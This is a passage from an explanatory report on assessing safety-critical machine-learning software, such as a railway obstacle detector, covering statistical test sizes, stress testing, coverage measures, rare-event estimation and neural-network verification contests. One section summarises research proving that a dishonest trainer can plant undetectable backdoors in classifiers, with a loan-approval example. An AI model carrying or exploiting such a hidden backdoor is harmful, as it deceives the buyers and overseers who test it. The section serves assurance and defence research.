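Test records often list failures without their type. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* examines how this affects a conservative assessment. Its example is a monitor in a self-driving car that can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. The assessor wants to be 95% confident in a limit on the sum of the two failure rates.

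Distinguishing between the two types of error makes no difference until the first failure. In one calculation, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. An assessor who doesn't know the type of error needs roughly 10 billion further successes to regain 95% confidence. An assessor who does know it needs about 10 trillion, even after assuming that neither type can be rarer than some tiny minimum. Without that assumption, no number of further successes is enough for the second assessor.

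The reason is the worst prior. An assessor who knows only the total failure rate can't rule out a prior in which good monitors never miss a danger and fail only by raising false alarms. Under that prior, a recorded miss shows that the monitor isn't a good one, and later successes can't change that. If the record lists only "one failure", it might have been a false alarm, so the assessor keeps some confidence in the monitor. Someone who applies a supposedly cautious method to the vague record can therefore end up more optimistic than someone who knows the failure was a miss.

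Few engineers would believe that good monitors never miss, so the infinite result is mainly a warning about priors that allow a probability of exactly zero. The factor of a thousand is harder to dismiss because it remains when the assessor excludes that possibility. If two failures of unknown type occurred, the paper's remedy is to calculate the confidence for two misses, two false alarms, and one of each, then use the lowest. For a railway, it is simpler to record the type of every failure from the start.

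### Correlated tests and reused test sets

All the sample sizes above require independent tests. Suppose the testers reach 2,995 images by filming 30 obstacles about 100 times each. If the detector tends to succeed on either all or none of an obstacle's images, they have effectively run 30 tests. Thirty successes show only that the miss rate is below 95 in 1,000, whereas 2,995 independent successes would show that it is below 1 in 1,000.

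If test results may be correlated, further successes can also lower confidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* replaces the assumption of independence with a model in which the result of one test can influence the next, and the assessor states how strongly they believe in independence. If they have any doubt, confidence first rises as successes accumulate, then falls towards zero, because a very long run of successes may just mean that conditions have stayed easy. The more firmly the assessor believes in independence, the later the decline comes, so testers have good reason to spread a test over many days, places and kinds of weather.

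Reusing a test set to choose between models makes a perfect score weaker evidence of a low failure rate. Suppose a manufacturer tries 20 versions of its detector on the same 2,995 obstacles and submits one with a perfect score. If every version has a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 and their misses are unrelated, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 64%. The chance is 5% for a single version chosen before the manufacturer sees the results.

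The manufacturer can correct for this by allowing each of the 20 attempts a 0.25% risk of error instead of 5%, which doubles the size of the test to 5,989 obstacles. The correction works even if engineers change the detector between attempts, provided that they learn only that the last version failed. If they see which obstacles it missed, they can train the next version on those images. That version may then find every obstacle in the test set and still miss obstacles in service, as Detector B did with its 5,000 photographs. The safest course is to keep a fresh sample for the final version and use it once.

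### Bounds from the training data

Training is the extreme case of choosing a model by its score on known data. The algorithm searches an enormous number of possible networks for one that does well on the training examples, so a low error on those examples proves little by itself. A generalisation bound corrects for the size of the search and limits the true error without a separate test set. In its simplest form, if the algorithm chooses among M possible models using n independent examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

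true error ≤ training error + √[(ln M + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2n].

With a million training images and 95% confidence, a tiny network with 100 parameters, each with 256 possible values, gets a margin of 1.7 percentage points. That is informative, but it is seventeen times the railway's whole allowance of 0.1%. A network with a million parameters, stored in the usual 32 bits each, gets a margin of 333 percentage points, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%.

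Researchers have found much tighter bounds by replacing the raw count M with measures of the trained network's actual complexity. In the MLEAP project, Galibert and colleagues tested a selection of these bounds on the gap between training and real performance. The bounds were precise enough to be useful for networks of moderate size but inconclusive for deep networks. They also behaved differently from one type of network to another, which made it hard to apply conclusions about one type to another.

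Galibert and colleagues also warn that some measures based on the size of a network's parameters correlate negatively with generalisation, so networks with better scores tend to do worse on new data. They recommend supplementing the bounds with statistical tests, simulation and analysis of the model's errors. An applicant with a deep network and a strict target therefore still has to collect fresh test data.

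### Extrapolating from confidence scores

Counting misses uses only one fact about each test, whether the detector succeeded. Its confidence scores contain more information. A detector that gave the wrong answer a score of 0.49 came close to failing, and one that gave it 0.02 did not. RoMA, a method for measuring robustness, uses these scores to estimate failure rates much smaller than a count could show. Levy and Perl describe four steps:

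1. Make many randomly altered copies of one image, within a chosen perturbation set.
2. Run the network on each copy and record the highest score that it gives to any wrong answer.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, apply a mathematical transformation and check again.
4. Fit the curve and read off the probability that a score exceeds the threshold at which the answer becomes wrong.

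gRoMA extends this to a whole category, such as pedestrians. It draws a random sample of images that the network classifies correctly, applies RoMA to each one and averages the results. A standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, then bounds the error that comes from having sampled only some of the images. Neither method needs access to the inside of the network, and both work at any size.

The fourth step of RoMA is the weak one. Suppose 1,000 altered copies give wrong-answer scores that average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the threshold is 0.50. The threshold is six standard deviations above the average, so a normal curve puts the probability of exceeding it at about one in a billion. But the highest of the 1,000 scores would probably be around 0.36, and counting failures alone would support a bound of only 3 in 1,000. The normal-curve estimate is three million times smaller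 because it assumes the scores still follow the curve beyond the highest one observed, where there are no data.

The check in the third step can't protect against this. Suppose 1 altered copy in 10,000 contains a glare pattern that makes the detector fail, while the scores of all the others follow the bell curve perfectly. A sample of 1,000 will contain no such copy 90% of the time. The scores then pass the check, and the method gives a failure rate of one in a billion when the true rate is one in ten thousand.

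In trials that Levy and Perl cite, RoMA's estimates for small aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons took less than 16 minutes and were within 1% of the exact answer, which a slower program can calculate. In trials on language models given text with random typing errors, the scores often failed the check for normality, but in a comparison with exact results the estimates were off by at most 0.17 percentage points, for example 94.44% against 94.61%. These trials show that the method can measure common failures well, but they don't support claims about failure rates of one in a billion, because an error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 in 1,000, more than the railway's entire allowance.

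Levy and Perl nevertheless propose using gRoMA to support that claim. In their example, a regulator limits failures of a car's emergency braking to one in a billion hours, and the developer certifies the vision system with gRoMA. They present this as a proof of concept and leave testing on a real system to future work. Three problems would need fixing first. The procedure compares a probability per altered image with a limit per hour. It starts from images the network already classifies correctly, so a detector could miss half of all pedestrians and still score well on the others. And if the scores fail the normality check, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the perturbation set until they pass, although the range of changes should depend on what the camera will meet on the road.

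Hoeffding's inequality adds another obstacle because it requires very large samples. Levy and Perl note that developers can use it to calculate the necessary sample size in advance. For a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, they would need about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, each with its own set of altered copies. To show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion by simply counting failures, they would need 4.6 billion tests without a failure.

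## What does stress testing add?

A statistical test samples inputs in proportion to how often they occur in use, so it includes few from rare conditions such as fog. A stress test concentrates on conditions in which the model is likely to fail, however rare they are.

Stress testing can mean three activities. With a fixed suite, testers measure the model's accuracy on each prepared set of hard inputs. In an automated search, an algorithm varies the conditions until the model fails. In rare-event estimation, engineers calculate how often such failures would occur in service. Only rare-event estimation produces a number that a railway can compare with its limit of 1 miss in 1,000.

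### Testing out of proportion

Concentrating tests on rare conditions doesn't always find more faults. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) compares the two strategies using a simple model in which a car has one fault, which engineers fix if a test reveals it. The same model works for the train. Suppose testers divide the operating environment into 100 conditions and can run 1,000 tests. They can draw all 1,000 in proportion to how often each condition occurs in operation, or run ten in each condition.

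| | Fault in a rare condition | Fault in a common condition |
|---|---|---|
| Share of obstacles that appear in the condition | 0.1% | 20% |
| Miss rate within the condition | 10% | 0.5% |
| Chance of finding the fault with proportional tests | 10% | 63% |
| Chance of finding it with ten tests per condition | 65% | 5% |

Ten tests per condition usually reveal the fault in the rare condition, where a proportional sample would include only about one test. But they usually don't reveal the fault in the common condition, which causes ten times as many misses in service. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither strategy is better in general. They also cite E. Adams's study of large IBM software systems, in which more than 60% of the bugs each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing hundreds of bugs like these would hardly make the product safer.

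### Fixed suites and underspecification

Fixed suites can reveal differences between models that an ordinary test can't. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, use three kinds:

- Stratified tests compare groups within the ordinary test data, such as the detector's miss rates for adults and for children.
- Shifted tests change the data as a whole, for example by using a new type of camera.
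- Contrastive tests alter single inputs and check whether the output changes as it should, for example after adding rain to an image.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same photographs with the same program. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that starts the program's random choices. They then tested all 50 on ordinary photographs, on strongly distorted ones, and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

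| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The drop in average accuracy was expected, since researchers already knew that such networks are less accurate on distorted images. The new finding was how much accuracy varied between copies. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 copies typically differ by about half a percentage point on ordinary images and 11 points on pixelated ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was also almost no help in predicting its accuracy on distorted ones.

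D'Amour and colleagues call the cause underspecification. Many different networks fit the training data and pass the ordinary test equally well, and the training program returns one of them more or less arbitrarily. More data and a larger network didn't remove the problem. They repeated the experiment with 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier first trained on 300 million images. Average accuracy on pixelated images was much higher, at 55.5%, but the copies' accuracy still varied by 1.9 points when the contrast changed, compared with 0.1 on ordinary images.

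The same thing happened with medical models meant for real use. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, then tested them on 287 images from a camera type absent from the training data. The copies differed more on these images than on the ordinary test, and by more than the smaller sample would explain (p = 0.007). The evidence was weaker for ten copies of a network that classifies skin conditions. Their accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but the difference was statistically significant for only one type (p = 0.03), in an analysis D'Amour and colleagues call exploratory.

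A stress result therefore applies to one set of parameters. If a manufacturer retrains the train detector, even on the same images, the testers have to run the suite again. Because stress scores vary between trained copies, the manufacturer can also train several and keep the one that does best, as long as the testers then check it on fresh stress data. But none of these scores is a failure rate in service. How much an accuracy of 19.7% on heavily pixelated images matters depends on how often the camera produces them.

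### Searching for the likeliest failure

A fixed test suite contains only conditions that somebody thought of. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that searches a simulator for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. The likelihood matters because almost any vehicle will crash if the simulator makes its surroundings dangerous enough, for instance by having an oncoming car swerve into its lane at the last moment.

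For the train, the method would work as follows:

1. Engineers build a simulator that contains the detector, the train and its surroundings. They also specify how likely each disturbance is at each moment, such as a burst of snow, noise in the camera, or a step by a person near the track.
2. A search algorithm chooses the disturbances moment by moment until the train hits an obstacle or the time runs out.
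3. The algorithm receives a reward. For each disturbance x in a situation s, it gets log p(x | s), the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. At the end, it gets a bonus if the train hit the obstacle. If not, it gets a penalty equal to the miss distance, which is how far short of the obstacle the train stopped.
4. The algorithm runs the simulation again, favouring choices that have led to higher rewards. After a set number of runs, it returns the best one.

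The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, so if the bonus is large enough, the run with the highest reward is the most likely failure. For example, five disturbances that each have a probability of 1 in 10 have a joint probability of 1 in 100,000. Four disturbances that each have a probability of 1 in 2 and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 have a joint probability of 1 in 16,000. If both sequences end in failure, the second therefore earns a higher reward, even though it includes a much rarer disturbance. The miss distance guides the search before it has found any failure, because it distinguishes a near miss from a run in which nothing happened.

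Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which stores the choices it has tried as a branching tree. In each run, the algorithm follows branches that have led to high rewards, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. It then adds a new branch and completes the run with random choices. It doesn't need access to the internal state of the simulator or the system under test, because it controls only the seeds of the random number generator and can return to an earlier situation by replaying them. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) replaced the tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose the disturbances. This method found failures that were more likely to occur, and it used less computation.

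Lee and colleagues used tree search to test prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They defined a failure as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found failures in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters among three. Plain random simulation found none in the same computing time.

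Stress testing also showed how the failures happened. In one, ACAS X told a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot responded, so the pilot began the climb from below the other aircraft. In another, three aircraft sent each other conflicting messages, and the system told all three to keep the same vertical speed. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

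The algorithm chose the disturbances, so its find rate of 18 in 100 is not a collision rate. The evidence that ACAS X is safer than its predecessor came from ordinary simulations of between 100,000 and 75 million encounters, in which ACAS X reduced the probability of a near collision by 17% to 54%. Lee and colleagues give a probability density for each failure they describe, but these densities can only be used to rank individual sequences of events, and a failure rate has to include every sequence that ends in failure.

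### Does neuron coverage predict faults?

Programmers often judge how thorough a test is by the share of the code it runs, because a test can't reveal bugs in lines it never runs. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced a similar measure for neural networks, called neuron coverage. It is the share of neurons (the network's basic calculating units) whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. A standard set of 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered between 58% and 84% of the neurons in three networks.

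Later experiments mostly found that neuron coverage doesn't predict faults. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) reviews 19 empirical studies. Li and others reported in 2019 that measures based on neuron outputs had no significant correlation with errors on natural inputs. In 2024, Yan and others compared test sets of equal size with different shares of adversarial examples. Measures based on neuron outputs again did not track the errors, but surprise coverage did. Surprise coverage measures how widely the test inputs range from familiar to unfamiliar, based on the network's internal activity on its training data.

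Surprise coverage isn't reliable either. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) found no significant correlation between one version of surprise coverage and the number of faults for any of the networks and datasets it examined. Zhou and others found in 2025 that some coverage measures correlate with failures, but the correlation changes with the data and the size of the test set.

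Some measures also have mathematical defects. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines Neural Coverage, a newer measure that uses the variance of neuron outputs instead of a threshold. If two test images give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two images with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the larger test set contains every image in the smaller one.

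Neural Coverage's designers suggested ignoring any image that would lower the score. The score then depends on the order of the images. It is 100 if the testers start with ±10, and 62.5 if they start with ±5. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. The score also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

Kim and colleagues also object to using coverage to measure how well a test set finds faults. A test set made up entirely of extreme cases may reveal many faults while covering little of the network's normal behaviour. If a manufacturer reports 95% neuron coverage, the railway still knows very little about how many obstacles the detector will miss.

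### From found failures to failure rates

Once a search has shown that the detector can fail, engineers can estimate how often it will. With plain simulation, they draw scenes from the operational distribution and count the failures. For a small failure rate r and n runs, the relative standard error is about 1/√(nr). Reducing it to 10% takes about 100 failures, so estimating a rate of one in a million takes about 100 million runs.

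Importance sampling needs far fewer runs because the engineers simulate dangerous scenes more often than they occur, then correct for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of scene x in service and q(x) its probability in the simulation. Let f(x) be 1 if the detector fails in that scene and 0 if it doesn't. After n scenes drawn from q, the estimated failure rate is

r ≈ (1/n) × [f(x₁) p(x₁)/q(x₁) + … + f(xₙ) p(xₙ)/q(xₙ)].

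Suppose 1 obstacle in 10,000 appears in dense fog, and the detector misses 1 in 100 of these and no others, so its overall miss rate is one in a million. If the engineers put dense fog into half of the simulated scenes, each foggy scene gets a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002. Among 20,000 runs, about 10,000 are foggy and 100 of those fail. The estimate is 100 × 0.0002 ÷ 20,000, or one in a million. Its standard error is about 10%, and plain simulation would need 5,000 times as many runs to match that.

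This saving depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose the detector also misses every tarpaulin that blows onto the rails, and tarpaulins make up 1 in 100,000 obstacles, so the true failure rate is 11 in a million. There is a 90% chance that the 10,000 scenes without fog contain no tarpaulin, in which case the engineers will still report about one in a million, with an apparent error of 10%. An automated search beforehand helps, because the engineers can concentrate their runs on the kinds of failure it finds. Any kind it misses can still make the estimate much too low.

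Engineers can also use the cross-entropy method, in which an algorithm adjusts q as failures turn up. Multilevel splitting instead breaks a rare event into more likely stages. For the train, the stages might be that the detector hasn't reported the obstacle by 600 metres, then by 400, then by 200. If each stage has a probability of 1 in 100 once the previous one has occurred, the whole sequence has a probability of one in a million, but engineers can estimate each stage's probability with thousands of runs.

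Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, combine sampling with proof. Their tool, DiSE, divides a program's possible inputs into regions. It uses a solver, a program that settles logical formulas, to try to prove that the software behaves the same way throughout a region. If the proof succeeds, that region needs no further tests. DiSE samples from the others. Its final interval is wide enough to account for both the sampling error and the total probability of any regions it has neither settled nor sampled.

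In one example, a fault can affect only inputs of 50 or more, which occur 0.57% of the time. A single call to the solver rules out the fault for the other 99.43%, so each test in the remaining region gives as much evidence as about 176 tests drawn from all inputs. The saving grows with the share of inputs that the solver rules out. If a proof covers all but a millionth of the probability, showing that the failure rate is below one in a billion takes 3,000 runs without a failure in the remaining region, instead of 3 billion drawn from all inputs.

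In Ray and Thakkar's experiments on rare failures in particular regions, DiSE needed up to a hundred times fewer runs than plain sampling. It had no such advantage on a broader set of 126 programs, where plain sampling did better on 62 and DiSE on 64. All of these were ordinary programs that work with whole numbers. DiSE also assumes that the input distribution is known and that the inputs vary independently, which the pixels of a camera image don't. To get the same reduction in runs for the train detector, engineers would need a proof that covers nearly all the images it will process.

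### When a search finds nothing

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may have missed near collisions in the 82 two-aircraft encounters where it found none. Unlike a random sample, a search that finds no failures gives no upper bound on the failure rate, because its inputs don't follow the operational distribution.

Testers also have no agreed point at which to stop searching. Zhao and colleagues note that some stop once they have covered a list of conditions, but the list depends on an arbitrary choice about how finely to divide continuous quantities such as speed and visibility. Even at 100% coverage, testers don't know the remaining risk.

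The simulator may also be wrong. Zhao and colleagues propose checking it against a limited number of real tests. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios on the road (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). Chance in either sample and bias in the simulator could each contribute to the gap. Running more simulations reduces only the chance variation in the simulated sample.

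Zhao and colleagues require 95% confidence that the two estimates lie within 2 percentage points of each other. Their calculation gives 83%. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises this to 91%, and the simulator passes only after engineers improve it. They then run 50,000 simulations and get a 95% interval of 2.7% to 3.0% for the simulated near-miss rate. The uncertainty about the real rate is much larger, because the check allowed a gap of 2 points between simulation and road.

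A check like this is of little use for the train detector, since 2 percentage points is twenty times the railway's allowance. A small real sample can't support a much tighter check either. A detector that misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 has a 61% chance of finding all 500 obstacles in a real sample. If it does, a simulator in which it never fails would match the real data perfectly. Zhao and colleagues recognise this problem with rare failures and say that trust in a simulator must also come from evidence about its physics and how its developers built it.

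### Backdoors that no test can find

Black-box testing has a more fundamental limit when the buyer can't trust whoever trained the model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier. Anyone with the secret key can change the model's answer by altering any input very slightly. In their example, a bank buys a loan-approval model, and the seller offers customers a paid service that changes a few digits in their applications so that the model always approves them.

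If testers can run the model on any input but can't look inside it, no efficient algorithm can find them even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. An efficient algorithm is, roughly, one whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows. The proof relies on a standard assumption in cryptography, that nobody can efficiently forge a secure digital signature. This is unproven, but the security of online payments and software updates depends on it.

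The backdoor hardly changes the model's average error on ordinary inputs. A statistical claim that the train detector misses at most 1 obstacle in 1,000 can therefore be true as long as nobody uses the key. Once somebody does, the inputs no longer follow the distribution that the testers sampled.

For some simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues prove a stronger result, under other standard assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard. Even a tester who has all the parameters and the training data can't efficiently distinguish a backdoored network from a clean one. This limits proofs as well as tests. A backdoored network doesn't withstand small changes to its input, so a sound verifier never certifies that it does. If an efficient, sound verifier regularly certified clean networks, it could be used to tell the two kinds apart, which the theorem rules out. Such a verifier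 must therefore fail to certify nearly all clean networks, even if they are perfectly robust.

A buyer who can't detect a backdoor can try to prevent one by checking the training process, including the data, the program and the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this suits a buyer who knows how to train the model and is only renting computing power. The check is much harder for a railway that is paying for the manufacturer's expertise.

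## Can a network be proved correct on every input in a region?

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested. The verifier has to show that the network's output satisfies the specification for every input in a stated region. For the train detector, the region might be one photograph of a cow on the line, together with every copy in which each pixel value differs by at most 1%. The specification might be that the score for "obstacle" stays above the score for "no obstacle". Li and colleagues treat this as a minimisation problem, in which the verifier searches the region for the smallest value of the "obstacle" score minus the "no obstacle" score. If that value is above zero, the detector reports an obstacle in every copy.

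Nobody can run the detector on all the copies. Even if each of the image's six million values had only two settings, the number of copies would have 1.8 million digits. A verifier instead analyzes the network's calculations.

### Why the cases multiply

Most networks that verifiers handle consist largely of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit computes a number z by adding a constant to a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. It outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The unit is "on" when z is positive and "off" when it is not. If no unit switches between on and off within the region, the network reduces to one linear formula there, and finding its smallest or largest value is easy.

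The verifier can't determine the sign of some units, because z may be positive for some inputs in the region and negative for others. Each undecided unit doubles the number of cases, so ten give 1,024 combinations of on and off, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A larger region usually leaves more units undecided, so a proof for changes of 3% is much harder than one for 1%.

### A proof by hand

A network with two ReLUs is small enough to verify on paper. It computes

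f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 × ReLU(x − 0.5),

and the claim is that f(x) is at most 0.6 for every x from −1 to 1.

1. Start with ranges. The first unit receives a value between −1 and 1, so it outputs between 0 and 1. The second receives a value between −1.5 and 0.5, so it outputs between 0 and 0.5. The largest result would come from a first output of 1 and a second output of 0, so f(x) ≤ 1. This is true but too weak to prove the claim. It also combines outputs that never occur together, because the first unit outputs 1 only at x = 1, where the second outputs 0.5.
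2. Replace the ranges with straight lines, which keep track of x. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line 0.5x + 0.5, and ReLU(x − 0.5) never falls below the line 0.25(x − 0.5). Therefore f(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 − 2 × 0.25(x − 0.5) = 0.75. This is better, but still above 0.6.
3. Split the region at x = 0 and bound each half separately. From −1 to 0, both units are off, so f(x) = 0. From 0 to 1, the first unit is on and outputs exactly x. The second is still undecided, but it never falls below 0.5(x − 0.5). Therefore f(x) ≤ x − 2 × 0.5(x − 0.5) = 0.5, and the claim is proved.

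The last bound is exact because f(0.5) = 0.5. If the claim had been that f(x) is at most 0.4, x = 0.5 would have been a counterexample, and a verifier would probably have found it with an attack before attempting a proof.

| Step | Method | Upper bound on f |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges | Interval bound propagation | 1 |
| Straight lines | CROWN and α-CROWN | 0.75 with the best slope |
| Straight lines after a split | Branch and bound, for example with β-CROWN | 0.5 |

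Any slope from 0 to 1 is valid for the lower line in step 2, but a slope of 0 gives a bound of 1, and a slope of 1 gives a bound of 3. CROWN chooses slopes by a fixed rule, while α-CROWN searches for the best ones. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, a worked example for engineers, notes that this search takes extra memory and time.

Branch and bound repeats step 3. It splits a region, bounds each part, discards the parts it has proved, and splits the rest again. Repeated halving with ranges alone would also prove the claim about f, but would need six pieces instead of two. Better bounds therefore reduce the number of splits needed, and much of the work in verification goes into balancing the quality of the bounds against the number of splits.

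In the example, splitting the input also fixed the sign of the first unit. In a deep network, a verifier can instead split on the sign of a unit in a middle layer, and β-CROWN includes that condition when it calculates the bounds. Which split works better depends on the number of inputs. Halving each of five inputs gives 32 pieces, but halving each of the 3,072 values in a tiny colour image gives a 925-digit number of pieces. Verifiers therefore tend to split on inputs when a network has only a few, and on units when it processes images.

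### Solvers and the worst case

Another approach is to translate the whole problem into a form that a general-purpose solver accepts. Suppose a unit receives z, which lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, and outputs y. A mixed-integer solver can represent the unit exactly with a switch d, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u × d, y ≤ z − l × (1 − d).

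The inequalities force y to equal z when d = 1 and to equal 0 when d = 0. The solver then searches over the settings of all the switches. Satisfiability solvers also search over on and off settings, and some, such as the verifier NeuralSAT, record combinations they have found to be impossible so that they never explore them again.

These solvers and branch and bound are complete for ReLU networks, but their running time can grow exponentially with the number of units. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. No one knows an algorithm that solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly, and such an algorithm for one of these problems could be used to solve all the others quickly too.

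The proof shows that a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose a puzzle has true-or-false variables A, B and C, and one of its conditions is "A or B or not C". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the formula 1 − ReLU(C − A − B) equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. A network can add up one such formula per condition and use extra units to rule out inputs between 0 and 1. An input that reaches the maximum total is a solution to the puzzle, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

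Approximating the answer is also hard. Suppose a network withstands all changes up to some size. Li and colleagues report that no fast verifier can be guaranteed to certify even a fixed fraction of that size for every network, unless every NP-complete problem has a fast algorithm.

These results concern the worst case, and trained networks can be much easier to verify. Even deliberately encoded puzzles can be manageable when they are small. In the 2026 contest that Ladner and colleagues report on, four verifiers solved all 100 such puzzles, each with up to 100 variables.

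### The limits of bounding one unit at a time

The bound of 0.75 in the hand-worked example is the best any method can achieve if it draws straight-line limits around each unit separately and doesn't split. At x = 0.5, the limits allow the first unit to output 0.75, although its real output is 0.5, and the second to output 0. Because the limits allow both outputs at once, more computing time can't improve the bound. In a deep network the errors also accumulate, because loose limits in one layer widen the ranges in the next and leave more units undecided.

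A verifier can get past this barrier by bounding several units together. For the two units in the example, exact joint limits would give 0.5 without a split. But a group of units has many more possible limits than a single unit, and Li and colleagues put the computational complexity of such methods between cubic and exponential. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that combines the methods in the table, adds some joint limits, called cutting planes, then splits where they aren't enough.

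Comparing α,β-CROWN with SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in the contest, gives a direct measure of how much this extra work achieves. SuperSimple runs an attack and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting. On a malware-detection benchmark, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121. The counts were 54 and 139 on aircraft collision-avoidance networks, and 0 and 127 on networks that sort small photographs into 100 classes. The last comparison was especially hard for SuperSimple because the benchmark's designers had removed the images that plain CROWN could certify.

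### Collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid collisions. It is related to ACAS X, the system that Lee and colleagues stress tested. The standard test for verifiers uses 45 small networks built for ACAS Xu, each with 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 parameters. Each network takes five numbers as input (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five possible advisories, including "clear of conflict". The advisory with the lowest score is chosen.

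Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. The contest checks the first four on all 45 networks and each of the others on a single network, for 186 instances in total. In 2026, three verifiers settled every one within the 116-second time limit for each instance. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to 47. In the original experiments, run times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

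- Property 1 applies when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The score for "clear of conflict" must then stay below a fixed limit. This holds for all 45 networks.
- Property 2 applies in the same situation and requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score of the five. This fails for many of the networks, including six of the first ten in the contest's list.
- Property 6, which MathWorks uses as its example, requires the network to advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is sufficiently far away. This holds for the one network on which the contest checks it.

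Since property 1 never fails and properties 5 to 10 account for only six instances, at least 41 of the 47 failures concern properties 2 to 4. A failure means a verifier found a specific situation in which the network breaks the rule. Whether the aircraft would collide depends on how both move afterwards.

These proofs are unusually informative because the inputs are physical quantities. An engineer can directly specify a region such as "every position beyond a certain distance", which covers an enormous number of situations. An engineer can't specify a comparable region directly in the pixels of a railway camera. A proof about the detector therefore usually covers only a small region around one photograph, and each additional photograph needs its own proof.

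### What the yearly contest shows about scale

The best evidence on what verifiers can handle comes from VNN-COMP, the yearly contest. Each instance consists of a network, a region, a condition on the output, and a time limit. The organisers group related instances into benchmarks and run every verifier on rented computers of equal cost, usually for at most six hours per benchmark. If one verifier reports a proof and another reports a violation, the second must produce an input that violates the condition.

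Points for correct and wrong answers determine a verifier's total on each benchmark. The best verifier scores 100 for that benchmark and the others score in proportion to their totals, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080. The 2025 scores come from Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and the July 2026 scores come from Ladner and colleagues.

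| Verifier | 2025 score (maximum 1,600) | 2026 score (maximum 2,400) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 (1st) | 2,344.0 (1st) |
| Vibecheck | did not take part | 2,278.6 (2nd) |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 (3rd) | 1,813.6 (3rd) |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 (2nd) | 1,725.5 (4th) |
| NNV | 796.4 (5th) | 1,149.5 (5th) |

Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, a new verifier, in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. It settled 3,108 of the 3,373 instances in the main part of the 2026 contest and gave no wrong answers; α,β-CROWN settled 3,164. Competitive verifiers had previously taken research groups years to write, so verifiers for particular industries may soon take much less work to build.

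The overall scores combine benchmarks with very different results. The next table gives the number of instances α,β-CROWN settled with a proof or a counterexample.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Photographs in 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 | 177 of 200 |
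| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 43 of 45 | 36 of 45 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 | 123 of 200 |

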